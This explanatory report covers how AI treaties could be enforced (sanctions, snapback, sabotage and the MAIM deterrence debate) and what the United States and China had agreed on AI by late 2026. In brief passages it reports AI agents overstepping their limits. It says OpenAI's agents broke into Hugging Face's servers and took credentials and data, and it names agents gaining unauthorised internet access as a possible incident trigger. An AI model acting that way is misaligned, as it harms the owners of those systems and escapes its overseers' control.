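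Rules on AI weapons are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for checking them as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years of work, because inspectors would have to examine software inside the equipment that armies most want to hide. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

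## What could be done to a state that breaks the rules?

Inspectors can show that a state has broken an AI agreement, but punishing it is up to other governments. Their options range from a critical report to an air strike. The mild measures are easy to take and clearly legal but often too weak to change a government's mind, and the harsh ones could start a war. Almost all of them work better against a small country than against the United States or China.

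### From publicity to force

| Measure | Who can impose it | How fast | Against whom it is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | An inspection body, or any government with evidence | Days | States that care about allies' and customers' trust |
| Loss of benefits, such as votes or technical help | The institution itself | Weeks | States that depend on those benefits, mostly poorer ones |
| Trade limits | Any government alone; the Security Council for all states | Weeks to months | Small economies that rely on trade |
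| Withholding chips and chipmaking tools | The few countries that make them | Days to stop sales, but months or years to have much effect | Most states; China less so, and the United States hardly at all |
| Financial sanctions | Mainly the United States and Europe | Days | Most states, though using them against China would be very costly |
| Sabotage | A few states with skilled intelligence services | Hours if they have prepared, otherwise months or years | Possibly any state, with uncertain results |
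| Force | States with strong armed forces | Hours to weeks | States with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally |

The first step is to publicise the violation, because governments need evidence to persuade others to do anything harsher. But a government that learns about a secret data centre from a spy may keep quiet to protect the spy.

A chip embargo is the measure best suited to AI, but a state could keep using the chips it already has, and those chips will do more each year as training methods improve. An embargo would therefore leave the state further behind its rivals without stopping its progress. It would work faster against a state that had just begun to build its data centres.

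### When does a penalty deter?

A state that weighs costs against benefits will comply if

G < p × L

where *G* is its gain from cheating, *p* is the chance that others detect the violation, and *L* is what the penalty would cost it.

Suppose a small country could earn $3 billion by hosting a secret training run. Inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it, and losing access to chips and foreign banks would cost the country $10 billion. The expected penalty is $5 billion, so the country is better off complying. Cheating would pay only if the chance of detection fell below 30%.

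Now suppose a permanent member of the Security Council could gain $200 billion by breaking the rules, and the chance of detection is again 50%. The member can veto UN sanctions, so *L* is zero and so is the expected penalty. Better inspection can't solve this, because the expected penalty would be zero even if detection were certain. Without the veto, full sanctions would cost the member $600 billion, and the expected penalty of $300 billion should be enough to deter it.

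Other governments could still act without the Council. If their measures would cost the permanent member $150 billion and the chance of detection were 50%, the expected penalty would be $75 billion, well short of its gain. To outweigh that gain, the penalty would have to exceed $400 billion, and the governments would have to keep it up while the permanent member retaliated.

These figures are invented, and real governments don't have such clear numbers. The formula also assumes that a state can avoid the penalty by complying, which was not obviously true for Iraq.

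### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Security Council put Iraq under a trade embargo in August 1990, four days after it invaded Kuwait. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out, the Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and kept the embargo in place until it did. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of large quantities of weapons, although Iraq repeatedly obstructed them. Scher and colleagues cite the case as a precedent for their AI treaty and note that this obstruction led to a bombing campaign in December 1998. The United States and Britain carried it out without a new Council decision, and inspectors did not return for almost four years.

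After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. So the Council had largely succeeded in disarming Iraq, but neither it nor Iraq had been able to prove this. The embargo had also given Iraq little incentive to cooperate, because ending it required a vote that the United States could veto, and American officials had suggested that it would last as long as Saddam Hussein was in power. An AI treaty would need to specify exactly what a state must do to have a penalty lifted, and who decides whether it has done so.

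North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions within five days, with the support of China and Russia, and made them much harsher over the next eleven years. North Korea tested five more bombs in that time. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions were not enough to stop it. Its leaders evidently valued the bomb more than the trade they lost, and smuggling reduced that loss.

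In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored these sanctions, ending 14 years of UN monitoring. Britain has accused Russia of helping North Korea to evade the sanctions and of using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). If that is right, the veto protected one of Russia's missile suppliers. The problem in the second example above therefore extends beyond the five permanent members to any state that one of them wants to protect. A country that hosted data centres for a permanent member's companies could expect similar protection.

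Iran is the best example of UN sanctions working, at least up to 2015. The Council first imposed them in December 2006 and tightened them until 2010, while the United States and Europe added much more damaging measures against Iranian oil and banks. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and faced no UN penalty. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

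### How snapback reverses the veto

The negotiators of the Iran deal had to plan in case Iran cheated and Russia or China vetoed new sanctions. Their solution, in Security Council Resolution 2231, became known as snapback.

According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions then returned automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.

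Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can protect a violator by vetoing sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted, so a permanent member that accuses a state of a violation can restore them by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China could vote to keep the sanctions lifted, but a single veto from France, Britain or the United States would bring them back.

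France, Germany and Britain started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief, so the proposal failed without a veto. A later attempt to delay the sanctions also failed, and they returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, stop arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles (The Times of Israel, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

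Russia and China say none of this was valid. They argue that the United States had abandoned the deal and the Europeans had broken it too, so none of them had the right to use its penalties. In their view, the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. France replies that it never broke its obligations. In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting about the restored sanctions. Russia and China objected but could not block the meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

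The sanctions returned on paper, but restoring the arrangements for monitoring them required new decisions, which Russia and China could block. The National reported that the two countries rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat had proposed for the monitoring panel. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported it. The sanctions committee still had no chair at that point and could do no work. Britain insisted afterwards that the sanctions still bind every UN member, which is probably right in law. But a government that shares Russia's view can ignore them without a UN panel reporting it.

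The IAEA still reports on Iran, though it has had trouble carrying out inspections. In September 2026, its board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. A day later, Russia and China opposed an attempt to revive the sanctions committee, according to Massoud (2026) in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

### Could an AI treaty copy it?

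The Security Council could adopt a resolution that lists sanctions for breaking an AI treaty, suspends them at once, and restores them 30 days after a complaint unless the Council votes to keep them suspended. Resolution 2231 suspended sanctions that had been imposed on Iran years earlier, but there are no UN sanctions over AI, so the permanent members would have to create them first. Learning from the Iran case, the drafters could also appoint monitoring experts, choose a committee chair and set aside money in advance, so that monitoring would resume along with the sanctions.

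The permanent members could probably accept this for third countries, as they did for Iran, which had no veto over Resolution 2231 and would be its only target. They would be much less likely to accept it for themselves. If China could trigger sanctions on the United States, it could also veto any resolution to lift them, so a false accusation could do lasting damage. The United States would have the same power over China.

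The two countries might accept a narrower version in a separate treaty. Members could promise to approve chip sales to one another for a year at a time. If the treaty's technical body found by majority vote that a member had committed a violation, approvals for sales to that member would lapse after 30 days unless two-thirds of the other members voted to keep them. No single state could start or stop the process, and the penalty would end when inspectors confirmed that the violation had ended. This would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips. It would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, unless Taiwan was willing to withhold manufacturing, and the Netherlands chipmaking machines, from their most important protector.

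A thirty-day countdown is also slow compared with AI training, since a large data centre could pass the MIRI treaty's training limit in hours. The countdown could interrupt only a much larger run that took months. To prevent smaller violations, the threat would have to deter the state before training began.

### Penalties from outside the Council

Governments that cannot get a decision from the Council often act together without one. After Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a team to do similar work. The team publishes its findings, but Russia and China do not recognise it.

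Coalitions can also punish a permanent member. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The Council could not have done this, because Russia would have vetoed it. But the freeze did not stop Russia from fighting. A coalition could respond to an AI violation in the same way if its members were united, but they would be less united against China, because they depend far more on its exports than on Russia's. Few governments would join a coalition against the United States. US restrictions on chip exports are already a coalition measure of sorts, because they rely on Dutch and Japanese cooperation over chipmaking machines.

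Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, which range from sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes.

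In an emergency, a state could take such action without waiting for the council. The parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate for it, and a country that had left the treaty would remain a legitimate target. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the threat will deter better if everyone understands it. But a government that has lost a $50 billion data centre is unlikely to agree that the attack was justified, and countries outside the treaty would not have made the promise.

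Iran is again the main precedent for sabotage and bombing. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of its uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. These attacks did not resolve the dispute. In March 2026, France told the Security Council that nobody outside Iran knew enough about its 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By September, according to The Times of Israel, a wider war with Iran had lasted more than six months and reached a stalemate. Bombing can destroy equipment, but it also makes a government less willing to let inspectors in.

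### Does the threat of sabotage already deter?

In early 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers were already approaching a standoff over superintelligence. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence before its rivals must expect them to sabotage the project. The rivals don't need approval from a court or council, so a veto can't stop them.

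Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would have strong reasons to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence. The rival might invent weapons they could not counter, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles, and if it lost control of the system, they would be in danger too. For now, they would also have the means to stop it. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and advanced chips depend on a few vulnerable suppliers.

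The proposal is meant to make sabotage more predictable. States would tell one another which activities they would not tolerate, and would start with small, covert attacks before moving on to larger ones. They would mainly try to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They would also share information and allow inspections to avoid attacking because of a misunderstanding.

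MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The forbidden activity must require crossing a red line, and rivals must be able to monitor that line and describe it clearly. The threatening state needs the ability and the will to act. The expected damage must outweigh the gain, and the other side must take that balance into account when it decides what to do. MIRI concluded that MAIM fell short on several of these conditions, including the red line. AI companies are handing research over to AI systems gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point raise similar doubts about whether rivals could see the danger coming.

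MIRI also doubted that sabotage could stop a project. A developer that finds its training run corrupted can go back to a saved copy, and operators can switch off computers when an attack begins to spread. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the MIRI author had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it.

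Delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is large. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses it just as surely as a state whose project is sabotaged. If a project costs *c* and would be worth *G*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing is a bad bet only when

(1 − s) × G < c

To deter a state from a project that costs $50 billion and would be worth $200 billion if it succeeded, rivals need a better than 75% chance of stopping it. If success would be worth $5 trillion, they need a better than 99% chance. They would then probably have to threaten something besides the project, and that would bring them closer to war.

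Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The threat forces that state to spend money on defences, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate shows rivals what it intends. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also reject the demand for a precise red line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested this threat.

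That example supports being vague about the response more than being vague about the offence. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a recursion inside a company's data centre might look much like ordinary AI research. The nuclear threat also deters an attack that few governments have much reason to launch, whereas several companies openly want to automate AI research.

### The risk of war

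A state might bomb a data centre because its spies had wrongly reported that a rival was close to superintelligence. Another might attack early because it expected its rival's defences to improve. The victim might not limit its response to data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* cites the preventive wars that great powers have sometimes fought when they feared a shift in the balance of power.

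Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. In their view, clear warnings and gradual escalation would make the situation safer. They also dispute Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they see sabotage as self-defence against an aggressor trying to dominate everyone else.

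The fear of a rival's superintelligence would exist without MAIM, but governments' plans affect how they act on it. A military that has prepared to attack data centres, and has told its leaders that only a few months remain, is more likely to attack by mistake.

The argument also depends on the uncertain assumption that leaders believe superintelligence would be decisive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, gives the first step in its case for expecting Chinese sabotage odds of only about 70%, partly because Chinese officials may find such predictions too speculative. It also gives reasons to doubt that even very advanced AI could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, since dozens of warheads might survive. If so, a state that fell behind in AI could still protect itself and would have less reason to start a war to avoid falling behind.

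Another difficulty, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains, is that AI projects under such a regime must be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. That conflicts with the rules an AI treaty would need on protecting models from theft. If defences improved anyway, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

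MIRI would set the red line earlier, at a stage such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors can see these activities, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from superintelligence, so its rivals would have time to try sanctions before they considered an attack. But states would have to give up some useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that deterrence will lead to verified agreements, and they accept that better transparency could support earlier red lines. The two sides disagree mainly about whether states can rely on sabotage before they have such an agreement.

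## What have the United States and China accepted and refused?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI development or to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories. The American government openly opposes global regulation. China calls for international cooperation, and even an international institution, but has not said which rules it would accept for its own developers.

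### American policy before and after January 2025

Joe Biden's administration favoured international cooperation on AI, though mostly without binding commitments. In November 2023 the United States and China were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 without a vote. That September the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature. At home, Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. But he never proposed an international body with power over American companies.

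Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States declined to. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He also called a fixation on "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the General Assembly's appointment of members to its scientific panel on AI.

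The United States held the same position at the Security Council's meeting in September 2026. Trump told the General Assembly that month that he would not accept a "globalist scheme" for AI. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reported that he also announced in the speech that all US government documents would call the technology "super intelligence".

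Trump repeated the refusal on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements, which people had to manage very carefully. He therefore accepts that AI carries risks but objects to anyone outside the United States deciding what to do about them.

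Trump's administration has still joined some international arrangements. In February 2026 it signed a voluntary declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi, as did China. In September 2025 Trump offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, although that system would check for weapons rather than check AI itself. The United States also signed the San Francisco declaration of 15 November 2026 on protecting AI technology and its supply chains. Its nine partners, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, were Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The United States wants these friendly countries on its side in its competition with China, and the declaration does not restrict what American laboratories may build.

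### A voluntary accord with companies

On 29 September 2026, less than a week after the Security Council's meeting, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but it has no legal force.

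Biden had also started with voluntary commitments from companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised measures such as outside testing before release. The main difference is that his administration later added compulsory reporting.

The 2026 accord could produce useful evidence about safety, because an external auditor might see records that companies would never publish. But the accord is between an American president and American companies. It includes no commitments to China or any other government, and gives them no right to see what an auditor finds.

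### China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls on governments to keep AI under human control, to test AI systems and sort them by risk, and to respect one another's sovereignty. It opposes exclusive blocs and technological restrictions that hold other countries back. The initiative also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. That goes further than anything the United States has said under Trump, but the initiative does not specify what the institution could order or whether China would have to obey it.

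In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published an AI plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Chinese officials said the new organization would promote joint research, help poorer countries use AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. The organization could help write rules, and its benefits might attract members, but the proposal included no inspectors or penalties.

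In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, which the United States co-sponsored, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used the occasion to call on the United States to lift its technology sanctions, which he said would divide the world over AI standards and rules.

Since August 2023, China has required many Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register their models with the government. These checks deal heavily with political content, so they would need changes to work as a safety regime. But they show that the government will restrict Chinese companies when its own officials write and enforce the rules.

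Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 proposal offers to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese laboratories, limit training or share information about military AI. Many Chinese developers publish their finished models, which lets foreigners test them. Those tests reveal nothing about models that a company does not release, such as the one that caused most of the trouble in the Hugging Face breach.

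### From nuclear weapons to a dialogue, 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the understanding. It includes no way for either side to check compliance, and it does not clearly prohibit using AI to analyse early warnings or advise whoever makes the decision.

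Little came of it for the next eighteen months, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Trump travelled to Beijing, the first visit by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

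Bessent also spoke of a "protocol", meant especially to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Its purpose would have been close to that of an AI version of Resolution 1540, the Security Council's rules on private dealings in weapons of mass destruction. The two governments did not mention non-state actors in the terms they published in September, though Xi spoke at the White House of working together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI.

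### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Trump wrote beforehand that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* contrasted this with Xi's statement that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. At the White House, Xi also said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

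Each government then published a list of what the two had agreed. The White House's list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due "by November 2026", and the countries would set up a channel for "SI incidents". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same content, but calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

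The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The ministry kept using "artificial intelligence". The choice of term could matter a great deal in a treaty. A duty to report "superintelligence incidents" might cover every accident with an AI agent under the American definition, but none under the definition that most researchers use.

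Both texts commit the governments to very little. Exchanging views requires neither side to change anything, and the texts do not require technical experts to take part in the November exchange. According to the Korea Times, that exchange probably meant the next meeting between Trump and Xi. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued its steps towards cooperation because working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

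### What the incident channel still needs

The White House gave no date for the incident channel to start working. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom a foreign official should call. He compared the need for a channel to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin. A channel also requires both sides to be willing to talk. China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

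Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The United States does not yet meet the first condition, because no federal law specifically requires these reports.

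The channel's usefulness would depend on the threshold for using it. Triolo suggested one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

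Under Triolo's version, the United States would have had to tell China about the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI's agents broke into an American company's servers. It probably would not have had to under Chan's version, because the agents took credentials and data but did no comparable damage. Triolo's lower threshold would give better warning of a new kind of failure, but it would also require each government to admit embarrassing accidents that the other might never have discovered.

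Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In her view, both presidents should quickly learn of an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. After a deliberate attack, the government with the best information might be the one responsible, and it would have a strong reason to say nothing. The channel could still help an innocent government deny an attack before the other side retaliated.

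In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described larger aims for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Comparing tests would be more useful than exchanging views, because engineers could learn from it. But this was an American official's expectation, and the terms China had published did not include it.

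### Shenzhen and human control of weapons

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year, and talked for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures and unresolved disputes over technology. In its account, China called the talks positive and constructive. It promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which noted that the United States had not yet published its own account.

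The most specific news came the next day, when Bessent reported an agreement on military AI in a television interview. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, he described the agreement in three ways: first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

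These are very different commitments. The first version would forbid an air-defence system that chooses an incoming missile and fires at it by itself, because the system has made a military decision. The other two would probably allow it, because few officers would call one shot a major operation. TechRadar pointed out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do.

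Even a clear rule could fail in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. They would then, in effect, only be approving the machine's decisions.

According to the same report, no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. His remarks are compatible with Bessent's account but much more general, and only the American side has publicly described the military part.

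Nine months earlier, at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, 35 countries endorsed a set of principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China attended but did not sign. If Bessent's account is accurate, the two presidents have privately accepted something similar to what their governments would not endorse in public.

### Chips stay outside the talks

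The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Biden tightened the controls several times, and in his last week in office he issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. Trump's Commerce Department scrapped that rule in May 2025. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

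The H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026. Bessent called it a second-tier chip and said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, although as an official defending export controls, he had an obvious reason to think so.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including those on renting chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new restrictions, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

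China could restrict supplies too. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later that month. A wider trade truce between the two countries ran until 10 January 2027.

The governments have kept chips separate from their talks on AI safety. Greer said in September that the most advanced chips, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology", were not part of the negotiations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had suggested in May that discussing chips separately might create a better atmosphere, and he may well be right. But many proposed AI agreements use access to chips as the main reward for following the rules. Under jurisdictional certification, for example, a country that met the safety standards could keep buying chips. The published American and Chinese terms contain no such exchange,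 so China could not get better chips by accepting inspectors.

### Early December 2026

Neither government appears to have announced a working incident channel or a formal session of the AI dialogue by the beginning of December. Talks on military crisis communication were also moving slowly. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on the subject as soon as possible. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November but had still not finished the text a month later, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum covers the risk of accidents between armed forces, which both sides have discussed for decades, while an AI channel raises newer questions and has fewer officials available to answer them.

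Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said shortly beforehand the United States wanted strategic stability and was not trying to strangle China, but he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia.

In this table, "unanswered" means that a government has neither accepted nor refused the proposal in public.

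| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Binding global rules for AI | Refused | Unanswered; supports UN talks on an institution but has not said what would bind China |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Refused; voted against its members | Accepted |
| Bilateral talks on AI risks | Accepted in writing | Accepted in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Accepted in writing, with the details open | Accepted in writing, with the details open |
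| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Accepted in 2024, under Biden | Accepted in 2024 |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Accepted, according to Bessent | Unanswered; Xi supports human control of AI in general |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Accepted as an aim in Bessent's speech | Unanswered |
| International limit on training | Refused, since Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI | Unanswered |
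| Foreign inspection of laboratories | Unanswered, but hard to reconcile with rejecting central control | Unanswered; absent from its own proposals |
| End to American chip controls | Refused; licensed sales stop at the H200 | Its own demand |

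## What keeps the United States and China out, and what could bring them in?

The United States believes it is winning in AI, and China believes it can catch up, so a binding agreement would require both to give up something they want. They also distrust each other, expect AI to strengthen their armed forces, and do not agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

### A lead to keep and a gap to close

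*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quoted Bessent on the AI race after the Shenzhen summit: "We must stay ahead." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, agrees that the United States has the advantage. But he thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA.

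It is less clear what China is trying to catch up with. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies have put much of their effort into cheap models that spread widely. But the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) reported McGuire's view that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. If Rendall and colleagues are right, China would lose less from a ban on superintelligence than from a limit on all frontier AI.

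Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. That would rule out even a training limit that was identical for both countries, because the United States would still have more chips and better existing models. Americans could object to the same limit because it would stop them extending their lead while Chinese companies copied what already exists.

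### Distrust, armies and the Senate

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejected a deal with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is too pessimistic about verification, since inspectors could already count the chips at large sites. But a dependable system is probably years away. His position also has some historical support, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme.

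The distrust now extends to ordinary AI products. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials using export controls to decide who may use the strongest American models, partly because they fear Chinese attacks on infrastructure. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, alleging that the models enable American surveillance.

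AI's military value makes restraint even harder. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says both armed forces are drawn to AI for intelligence analysis, targeting, command and control, and routine office work. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A country can scrap its nerve gas and keep its chemical industry, but the same general-purpose AI model can serve both a hospital and a missile unit. If an agreement exempted military AI, each government would suspect the other of moving forbidden work into military laboratories.

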